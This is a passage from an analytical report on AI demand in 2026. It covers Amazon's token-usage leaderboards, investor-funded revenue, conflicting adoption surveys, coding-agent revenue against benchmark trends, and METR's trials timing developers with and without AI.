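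At Amazon, the waste was more deliberate. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff were using an in-house tool called MeshClaw for unnecessary tasks to show managers that they were using AI. Ars Technica carried that report as *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). A second Financial Times report that month covered a ranking called Kirorank. ScienceToStartup's *Amazon has shut down an internal leaderboard* (2026) attributes it to the journalist Rafe Rosner-Uddin. According to The Decoder's summary of the second report, *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, some workers set agents to pointless tasks to climb the ranking. This raised Amazon's costs, and the company closed the ranking.

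Amazon disputes part of this account, telling reporters that employees built KiroRank informally and that it was never meant to encourage AI use for its own sake, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). But the company had a target of more than 80% of developers using AI every week. 404 Media independently found employees who admitted cheating, including one who cheated after managers complained of too little AI use. Amazon now counts "normalized deployments", a measure of useful AI-generated code, instead of tokens.

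Similar scores at Meta may have distorted Epoch AI's estimate of demand. For the low end of its range, Epoch assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as many tokens as Meta's employees, who used 60 trillion in a month. For the high end, it assumes that they would all spend up to the $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some engineers. Meta's total was about 0.5% of the tokens that Exponential View estimates all providers process, so a single employer can slightly affect the industry's totals.

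### How much growth would disappear

No public figure gives the investor-funded share of AI revenue, but it is possible to calculate what losing it would mean. Suppose investors pay for a share s of revenue, that money stops at once, and the rest keeps growing with a doubling time of d months. Revenue then needs

d × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) months

to return to its old level. The table uses the doubling times of the combined run rate for January to October 2026 (4.7 months) and for the slower stretch from mid-August (about 7.5 months).

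| Investor-funded share lost | Growth lost if d = 4.7 | Growth lost if d = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 1.1 months |
| 25% | 2.0 months | 3.1 months |
| 50% | 4.7 months | 7.5 months |

If the end-of-October run rate of $131 billion fell by a quarter, it would be $98 billion, slightly below its mid-August level. This would be a severe shock to companies with large fixed commitments but would hardly change a comparison with benchmarks over several years. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because a funding crisis would probably also make other customers more cautious.

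A rising investor-funded share would inflate revenue growth. If that share had risen from 10% to 30% during 2025, the rest of revenue would have grown 3.7-fold, compared with 4.7-fold for total revenue, and would have doubled every 6.4 months instead of every 5.4. But if developers had turned away a growing share of customers that year, demand would have grown faster than revenue.

### Evidence that could separate real from financed demand

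Renewals are one test of AI's value to customers, and Anthropic's contracts make them unusually frequent. Customers can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so most of them in effect decide every month whether to continue. Their continued spending is better evidence that they value the service now than a long contract would be, though it is a weaker guarantee of future revenue. Renewals will become less informative as Anthropic moves large customers to multi-year deals with fixed minimum payments in return for lower prices.

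Average retention figures can still mislead. In June, PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper limit of 170% until the prospectus provided data on groups of customers. The figure in the prospectus was about 900%. Even that does not show that demand will last, because a start-up with plenty of cash can increase its spending ninefold until the cash runs out. Separate retention figures for profitable customers and for those still relying on investors' money would be much more useful, as would data on customers whose discounts had ended.

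Customers' profits are a more direct test. Rogelberg reports that profit margins at seven of the largest US technology companies rose from 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the rest of the S&P 500 grew by only 10%. These figures show little sign of widespread returns from AI outside technology, but many other things also affect margins.

Measures inside a single firm are easier to interpret. Uber tracks the cost of each code change its engineers accept and how often they later have to reverse one. These records, combined with revenue from the features those changes produced, could show whether the revenue covered the cost of the tokens. Uber's August figures cover the cost of requests and sessions but not the extra revenue or profit the agents brought in.

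## How many people and firms use AI, and how intensively

Uber breaks down its AI bill by the number of users and how much each of them uses. The same breakdown is useful for a whole economy, but most adoption surveys measure only the number of users. Their results for the United States in 2026 range from about 20% to 75%, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use.

### Why adoption figures disagree

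The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of US firms using AI at 19.8% in early May 2026, after several months between 17% and 20%. The bureau surveys 1.2 million firms in rotating groups and gets about 20,000 answers every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function.

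*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that under the old question, the share grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. Under the new wording, the share was about 18% by the end of December. Most of this apparent near-doubling in three months almost certainly came from the change in wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

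The Census figure also weights every firm equally, and about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. The share of firms using AI can therefore be much lower than the share of workers whose employers use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

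Executives report much higher AI use. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about a thousand executives on which of seven technologies their firms used. Weighted by employment, 78% of firms used at least one, but the list included robotics and autonomous vehicles. The employment-weighted share using language models to generate text was 54%. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

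Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, measures AI adoption from spending instead of a survey. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm paid for an AI product during the month, and its sample covers more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a share of 56.8% for October 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) notes that the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. These omissions lower Ramp's figure, but it is still almost three times the Census figure. The most likely reason is a selection effect, because firms that choose Ramp are probably keener on new software than the average small business.

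The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey 5,000 to 6,000 adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter. They ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The share answering yes rose from 35.1% in May 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026, according to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, but fell to 40.5% in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The fall is probably too large to be chance, and the tracker includes no explanation for it. The yearly gain is therefore about ten points when measured to May 2026 but only three when measured to August.

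Surveys that include personal use can contradict one another. Wham (2026), writing for an industry association, reports in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* that 75% of Americans have used it, including people who tried it once and stopped. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 61.8% of working-age adults used generative AI in May 2026. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) put weekly use among all adults at 65% in the same month. Weekly users are a subset of all users, so the samples or the questions must differ in some important way.

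AI companies count users from their own records. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up 350 million in a year according to Rijo. Someone who opens each app once a month appears in every monthly count for Gemini but in only about one in four weekly counts for ChatGPT. Adding the two totals would double-count the many people who use both.

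| Measure | Population | What counts as use | Latest level | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | US firms | Any business function, past two weeks | 19.8%, May 2026 | 3.9 points in the year to September 2025 (old question) |
| Ramp index | Ramp's business customers | Payment for AI during the month | 56.8%, October 2026 | 1.7 points in two months |
| Workers' survey | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job | 40.5%, August 2026 | 3.1 points in a year |
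| ChatGPT | Users worldwide | Use during the week | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | 400 million in a year |
| Gemini app | Users worldwide | Use during the month | 1 billion, October 2026 | 350 million in a year |

### The ceiling on adoption

None of these measures is growing nearly as fast as time horizons, which have increased about sevenfold a year since 2023. None of them could grow that fast for long. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 100 million in November 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months. At that pace, its users would have outnumbered the world's population by around the start of 2028. But the count rose by half over the following year, a doubling time of about 20 months.

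ChatGPT gained about 30 million weekly users a month in the first period and about 34 million a month in the second. Its percentage growth rate fell because a similar number of new users joined a much larger base, which is typical of the middle of an S-curve.

The logistic curve used earlier for revenue fits the three ChatGPT user counts exactly if its ceiling is about 1.4 billion. That is a poor forecast because the curve has three parameters, so fitting it uses all three counts and leaves no data to test it. The ceiling can also rise if ChatGPT becomes useful to people who have no need for it today.

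Growth in adoption has to slow as it nears 100%. On an S-curve with that ceiling, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year, so a fall in that factor means adoption has slowed by more than the ceiling requires. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives the share of working-age adults who use generative AI for any purpose as 44.6% in August 2024 and 54.5% in August 2025. The tracker's figure for August 2026 is 60.8%. The ratio therefore rose from 0.81 to 1.20 to 1.55, which is growth of 49% in the first year and 29% in the second. In the year to May 2026 it grew by 50%, so at best adoption kept to its existing curve while capability accelerated.

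### How much each user does

According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of all work hours in which AI helped rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Dividing the second share by the first implies that weekly users had AI's help for about 14.5% of their hours at the start and 16% at the end. About three-quarters of the growth in the share of hours therefore came from additional users, and a quarter from more use by each. In August 2026 the share of hours fell to 5.3%.

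These hours are rough estimates. Respondents say on how many days they used AI and choose a range for the time per day, such as one to four hours. The economists take the midpoint of the lowest and highest possible totals. Someone who picks that range for all five days of a 40-hour week is counted as using AI for 12.5 hours, or 31% of the week, whether they actually used it for 70 minutes a day or nearly four hours. The question is also about time spent actively using AI, so it may miss an agent that works for two hours while its user is in a meeting.

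To measure intensity by task, the same researchers showed almost 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among the people who perform a given task, the share who use AI for it reaches half in fewer than 3% of tasks. The highest share is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

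Chat logs are another way to measure which tasks people use AI for. Anthropic's Economic Index uses them to classify what people ask Claude to do. Logs record actual behaviour, but they usually lack the user's occupation. In their working paper *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. One company's logs also cannot show how many workers never use AI, so they are better for tracking changes among existing users than for measuring adoption.

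A small group of people use AI far more heavily than the average suggests. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. They found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly, but the 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

Company spending is even more unequal. *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that median spending among the top 1% of firms was $7,400 per employee in July, more than 600 times what the typical firm spent. By October, the top group's median was $10,200 per employee per month, and the typical firm's was $16.32, up from about $12. Both had risen by roughly a third in three months, a doubling time of about seven months, although few additional firms had started paying. Kharazian considers the typical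 firm's growth sluggish, which is fair in dollar terms. The typical firm's spending would have to double about ten more times to reach what the top 1% already spend.

There is less evidence that firms leave agents to work entirely alone. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that businesses' token use, like their card spending, stays level through the working week and drops sharply at weekends. Agents that ran around the clock would raise weekend use. Firms could still be delegating substantial work during office hours, since an agent that an employee starts on Tuesday morning and checks that afternoon would produce the same weekly pattern.

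### What changed when better models arrived

Coding agents seem to have improved sharply around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025, so the November 2025 surveys are a convenient dividing line. The hours in this table are for computer and mathematical occupations and come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*.

| Indicator | May to November 2025 | November 2025 to May 2026 |
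|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers using AI for their jobs | up 5.7 points | up 4.5 points |
| Share of computing workers' hours with AI's help | down 2.2 points | up 5.5 points |

The number of users grew slightly more slowly after the new models arrived, while the share of work hours that computing workers spent using AI rose from 9.7% to 15.1%. This would be expected if better models mainly led existing users to do more with AI. However, the hours figure covers only one occupational group, and it fell by 2.2 points in 2025, when models were also improving, which suggests that the series is noisy.

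Spending by Anthropic's existing customers, which grew about ninefold in a year, supports the same conclusion, as does the rise in frequent use during 2026. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, doubling every four months. A poll of about 2,000 people, the size of the October survey in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage*, has a margin of error of around two points at these levels, so chance cannot explain the rise. But a share as low as 8% has room to grow quickly, and the fall in AI-assisted work hours that August suggests that much of the new daily use was outside work.

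Model releases also affected which company people paid. Among firms on Ramp, the share paying Anthropic rose sharply in early 2026 while the share paying OpenAI levelled off, and the share paying for any AI kept rising steadily. Intensity of use has therefore followed model releases more closely than the number of users has, but the clearest evidence comes from software work and a minority of heavy spenders.

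### Comparison with earlier technologies

Generative AI has spread quickly by historical standards. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of US households, and telephones about six decades. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Bick, Blandin and Deming count from each technology's first mass-market product. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was three and a half years before May 2026, which implies that computers took about ten years.

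Much of this advantage comes from building on the older technologies. Electricity needed wires in every street and a personal computer was a large purchase, whereas ChatGPT had a free version that ran on devices people already owned. The threshold for counting as a user is also low, so a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month may count the same as one who had a computer on the desk all day. The comparison therefore shows that people got access to AI quickly, but not how long firms will take to reorganise their work around it.

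The task survey contains some evidence of that second delay. Researchers' scores of how much AI could help with each job imply that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 16.8% do. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors are likely reasons, and better models would not directly remove either. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months also use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. If experience is the cause, use per person would keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving, and some of the recent growth in intensity may come from practice instead of better models.

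## Software engineering, where revenue follows benchmarks most closely

Programmers took up AI agents earlier than most office workers and spend far more on them, so a link between benchmark scores and sales should be easiest to see in software. Benchmark scores and sales grew at similar rates from early 2025 to early 2026, but their growth matched much less closely from month to month.

### What coding products earn

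Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, has long been a large buyer of Anthropic's models. According to Silicon Canals, press reports put its annualised revenue at $100 million in January 2025 and above $2 billion 13 months later, a doubling every 3.0 months. METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released a year later, a doubling every 3.3 months.

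Revenue and benchmarks match less closely than they appear to. Cursor's $2 billion revenue figure came from one unnamed person, and no auditor has checked it. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon's doubling time could be anywhere from two to five months.

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. In February 2026 Anthropic put Claude Code's run rate at more than $2.5 billion, over twice its level at the start of the year. The later Claude Code figures below are outside estimates. They come from 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) and, for July and August, from the data firm TickerTrends, as cited in DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, collected Anthropic's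 announcements of its total run rate up to May.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Code | Doubling time since previous row | All of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | about $1.2 billion | | $9 billion |
| 12 February | $2.5 billion | 1.4 months | $14 billion |
| End of March | $6 billion | 1.2 months | $30 billion (6 April) |
| End of April | $10 billion | 1.4 months | |
| 6 July | $14.3 billion | 4.3 months | |
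| 10 August | $15.1 billion | 14 months | $65 billion (end of July) |

Claude Code's share of Anthropic's run rate rose from about 14% in January to 22% at the end of July. Claude Code accounted for slightly less than a quarter of the company's run-rate growth over those months, and the run rate from everything else Anthropic sells grew about 6.5-fold.

Much of that other revenue also comes from coding, because Cursor, GitHub Copilot and similar products pay Anthropic for its models. A VentureBeat article reproduced by Longterm Wiki attributes about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue in 2025 to Cursor and Copilot. Claude Code's 22% is therefore a minimum for coding's share, which could be twice as high or more. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's would count some money twice, because Cursor pays part of its revenue to Anthropic.

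OpenAI reports that Codex, its coding agent, had fewer than a million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 5 million in early June. The August count of 20 million seems to include ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, which would overstate the growth in coding.

### The threshold of late 2025

You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold of usefulness around the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Many programmers remember it the same way. Willison calls it the "November 2025 inflection" and credits both Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. He also quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

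Karpathy's account is useful evidence because in October he had called the excitement about agents exaggerated. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* reports that he wrote 80% of his code by hand in November and left 80% to agents in December. Still, programmers have misjudged their own speed before, and those who noticed no change had less reason to write about it.

The sales figures fit the supposed threshold of November 2025 fairly well. Claude Code's run rate doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, nearly all of that before Opus 4.6 came out, and kept doubling every five or six weeks until the end of April. Growth then slowed sharply, so the figures roughly trace a new S-curve that started around the turn of the year. But Claude Code was already growing very fast before anyone could use Opus 4.5, having gone from nothing to about $1.2 billion in the seven months after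 its public release. Without monthly figures for late 2025, it is hard to say whether its growth changed in November. Cursor's twentyfold rise also began ten months before the supposed threshold.

Other things changed besides Opus 4.5. According to Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), the title of best model passed between the three big providers five times in November. Conffab's *WTF Happened in 2025?* (2026) points out that new harnesses (what METR calls scaffolds) arrived in the same weeks. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay by a programmer with almost four decades of experience, credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code harness. Anthropic also launched more than thirty products and features in January.

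Competition and subsidies probably helped too. According to AgentLab's *Inside OpenAI's Race to Catch Up to Claude Code*, Codex had 5% of Claude Code's usage in September 2025 and closer to 40% by January. Developers reported that OpenAI's $200 monthly plan gave them more than $1,000 worth of usage.

METR's time horizons show no jump to match the one programmers describe, but they don't need to. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour by hand, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, the programmer has to do the whole task anyway. The expected time with the agent is then

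30 minutes + (chance of failure × 60 minutes)

METR's logistic curve, with the same illustrative steepness as before (β = 0.7), converts the time horizon into an estimated chance of failure.

| Model | Time horizon | Chance of success on a one-hour task | Expected time with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 50% | 60 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 83% | 40 minutes |
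| Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 92% | 35 minutes |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet the programmer saves no time, which is compatible with the slowdown METR found in its early-2025 trial. With Opus 4.5 the same task takes a third less time. Opus 4.6 more than doubles the time horizon again but saves only five more minutes, because most of the remaining time is spent on briefing and checking. Even when benchmark scores improve smoothly, demand can therefore jump for one kind of task and then slow until agents become reliable at longer ones. The 30 minutes for briefing and checking is an assumption, and a better harness would lower it without any change in the model, which is one reason it is hard to divide the credit between the model and the harness.

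### Why software may be special

Checking takes the most effort in that example, but it takes unusually little in software. A programmer can run a set of tests in seconds, while a lawyer has to read a whole brief to find the invented citation. DoNews adds that when agents arrived, programmers were already working at a computer, with clear tasks and a codebase. An agent can read that codebase directly, whereas much of what an office manager knows isn't written down.

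Programmers often buy their own tools, so one who likes a new model can pay for a $20 or $200 plan the same day, without waiting for a purchasing department. Anthropic said in February 2026 that enterprise use had grown to more than half of Claude Code's revenue, so individuals and smaller customers must have provided at least half before that.

AI companies also train their models on these tasks. AgentLab reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted that Anthropic focused on coding early. Anthropic trained its models on messy real codebases as well as programming contest problems, a lesson OpenAI learned later. If that is why Claude Code took the lead, contest-style benchmarks would have predicted sales poorly, even in software.

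Anthropic earns much more from its heaviest coding users than from users who don't code. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users on Claude's Enterprise plan who don't code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users on that plan spend about 20 times as much, or roughly $1,500, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese analysis of the same prospectus. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets the heaviest coders against average office workers. A typical coder's bill would be a fairer comparison, but the figures given don't include one.

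Office work may be following software engineering with a delay. Scores on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark of professional tasks rose about as fast as software scores did. Anthropic says in its prospectus that businesses and individuals took up Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, faster than they had taken up Claude Code at the same stage. Faster uptake was easier to achieve by 2026, however, because Anthropic had far more customers to offer Cowork to. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex users in June and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

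### Do sales follow capability, or do labs improve what sells?

Better models increase sales, and sales help pay for better models, but these effects happen on different timescales. A new model takes months to train, so a rise in sales in the weeks after its release cannot have caused its development. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, weekly users of Codex more than tripled within about a month, according to company figures in Fortune (2026). A new desktop app came out at about the same time and may explain some of the growth, but the increase is still decent evidence that capability drives sales in the short run.

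Over a year or two, revenue also influences benchmark performance. By the middle of 2025, two coding products brought in roughly 30% of Anthropic's revenue, which gave the company a strong reason to make its next model better at coding. You and Bye describe a wider loop, in which revenue pays for computing power and computing power produces better models. The close match between Cursor's growth and METR's trend may partly reflect this feedback, so it is weak evidence for what would happen in a field that no AI company had made a priority.

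A model's effect on usage is hard to isolate, even over a few days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that Codex and ChatGPT Work together passed 8 million weekly users within days. But OpenAI had already dropped a five-hour usage limit, and on the day of the release it also merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work. A few days later, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, within hours of OpenAI's announcement that it had passed 7 million users.

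Price also mattered. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told staff that some heavy users of Claude Code had "ended up with a very high bill" and looked for an alternative. TickerTrends estimates that Claude Code grew 5.2% and Codex 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August.

PitchBook puts Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. But Mowshowitz lists Opus 4.8 among the versions that people disliked, and Claude Code's growth nearly stopped soon afterwards. Programmers seem to choose between models by trying them, and their opinions can differ from the benchmark scores.

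Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes another reason why revenue can diverge from benchmark scores. The company with the best new coding model attracts so many users that its service gets worse and its usage limits get tighter, and some users return to its rival. One product's revenue can therefore fall behind its benchmark scores even while the whole sector's revenue keeps pace. This may have happened in July, but nobody can confirm it without Codex's revenue figures.

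### What programmers produce with agents

Revenue measures what employers pay, which may differ from the value they get. Commits, the saved changes to a codebase, are a more direct measure of what they get. In February 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, double the share a month earlier. Since 1 January, Claude Code's weekly users had also doubled and its revenue had slightly more than doubled. These similar increases suggest that most of the growth in those weeks came from new users and that spending per user changed little.

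The share of commits could not have kept doubling every month, because it would have reached 100% in less than five months. It is also a flawed measure of output, because it leaves out private code, where most companies do their work. A commit can be a one-word correction or a whole new feature, and agents can produce large numbers of them for hobby projects that nobody else will use.

Counts of coding agents' work are also imprecise. Amplifying's *Cursor* counts 1.1 million public commits and pull requests by Cursor's agent as of 9 June 2026. (A pull request is a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main code.) Amplifying includes only work that it can trace to the agent, so its totals are minimums. Where it relies on agents labelling their own work, estimates for the largest agents can vary by 30 to 40% from one count to the next, which could hide several weeks of real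 growth.

Company figures give little information about total output. The payments company Stripe reportedly ships more than 1,000 AI-generated pull requests a week, which could be most of its output or a small part of it.

Willison recommends an account by Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, who started with simple programs for collecting data about YouTube videos before taking on a port of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, to another programming language. Porting is close to ideal work for an agent because the old program defines exactly what the new one should do, and its behaviour can serve as a test. A request for a feature that customers will like comes with no such definition or test. Impressive ports are therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but not of how much they help in an ordinary working week.

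Observational studies of teams could fill part of the gap. METR's second trial had problems because developers refused to work without AI, and METR plans to use more observational data (METR, 2026). It mentions both totals, such as the 4% figure, and detailed transcripts of people working with agents, for which it cites Sarkar (2025).

Studies usually compare the change in a team's output after it adopts an agent with the change over the same period at a similar team that has not adopted one yet. If the first team goes from 50 pull requests a week to 70 while the second goes from 50 to 60, the estimated effect is an increase of 17% (70/60 = 1.17), rather than the 40% in the first team's own records. This estimate can be too high if teams adopt agents just as they start a busy project, or if agents make each pull request smaller. It can be too low if the second team's programmers already use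 AI on personal accounts.

### The limit set by the rest of the job

A programmer also attends meetings, works out what to build, reviews colleagues' code and deals with failures. If f is the share of working time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

uplift = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

In the earlier example, the programmer spent 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding, so f was 30%. If AI makes coding five times faster, those 12 hours shrink to 2.4 and the week's work takes 30.4 hours. The uplift is 40/30.4, or 1.32.

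| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Uplift if that part is 5 times faster | Uplift if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 5.00 |

Extending a fivefold speed-up from 30% of the job to 50% raises output more than making the first 30% instant. But if reviewing the agent's code adds four hours to the week, the total rises to 34.4 hours and the uplift falls to 1.16. Scores on benchmarks of coding speed or task length could keep doubling while this programmer's output barely changed.

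Revenue can still grow quickly because it starts from so little. A programmer who moves from a $20 plan to $1,500 worth of tokens a month increases spending 75-fold, or by more than six doublings, for a productivity uplift that may never pass 1.43. But the limit on uplift eventually limits spending. If the programmer costs an employer $15,000 a month and the extra output is worth as much as the rest, an uplift of 1.32 is worth about $4,700 a month. Spending could double from $1,500 to $3,000, but doubling again to $6,000 would cost more than the whole gain. Most programmers spend much less than $1,500, so the sector still has room to grow. For the heaviest users, further growth depends on agents doing more of the job than writing code.

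### Scientific research, where scores rose and sales did not

Scores on science benchmarks have also risen quickly. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, scores on a set of PhD-level science questions rose by 1.3 logits a year, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to 79%. But according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company doesn't separately report any commercially significant revenue from scientific research.

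An example from September 2026 suggests why revenue follows benchmarks less closely in scientific research than in software engineering. Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system. The agents used 210 million tokens. Even at $50 per million, the output price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, a customer would have paid $10,500 for them, which a few software engineers can spend in a couple of months. The enzymes' function is still under investigation, and establishing it requires laboratory work. According to Sacra, how soon such findings become useful depends on physical experiments, data quality and clinical validation.

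Science probably differs less from software than the revenue figures suggest. Scientists can buy ordinary subscriptions or use Claude Code to analyse their data, and Anthropic would not record either as revenue from science. But research questions, unlike science exam questions, often have no clear answer, at least until someone has run the experiment. A laboratory that gets its hypotheses ten times faster still has to wait for its cells to grow, and there are far fewer scientists than programmers.

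## METR's trials of experienced developers: a slowdown, then a trial that could not be finished

Sales of coding products show what employers will pay, but employers can overestimate how much time a tool saves. METR has tried to measure the time saved directly by timing experienced developers on their own work, with and without AI. In its first trial, in early 2025, AI made them slower. In the second trial, which began that August, the estimates suggested a modest speed-up, but so many developers avoided working without AI that METR stopped trusting the design.

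### The trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. On average, they had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new work. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Coin flips then decided which tasks they could use AI on. Choosing the tasks first avoids a weakness of studies that count lines of code or pull requests, because AI can make code longer, or lead people to split one change into several pull requests, without any more work getting done.

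The developers finished 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. By chance, though, that group had slightly harder tasks, so METR adjusted for difficulty with a regression:

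log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not influence them. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. That interval corresponds to an uplift between 0.72 and 0.98.

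The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted savings of 39% and 38%. At the average effect, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken 48. They were reasonably good at judging which tasks would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, so the error was specific to the effect of AI.

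### Why the developers slowed down

The slowdown was possible only because developers misjudged the tools, since anyone who noticed that AI was wasting time could have stopped using it. METR examined 21 possible causes and judged five likely, including this over-optimism. The other four are the developers' familiarity with their code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten project knowledge that the models lacked. METR found evidence against six other causes and no clear evidence either way on the remaining ten.

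METR labelled 143 hours of the screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, but about 9% checking and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One participant told METR that he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before he undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

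AI did help with unfamiliar work. A developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code, estimated that a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. The slowdown was also larger on tasks where developers said they had a lot of experience. But METR collected ratings of experience for only the second half of the tasks, and it warns that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

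Some developers may have knowingly traded speed for comfort. One said that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. A company selling such a tool could therefore grow its revenue and keep its customers even if the tool saved no time.

### Objections to the result

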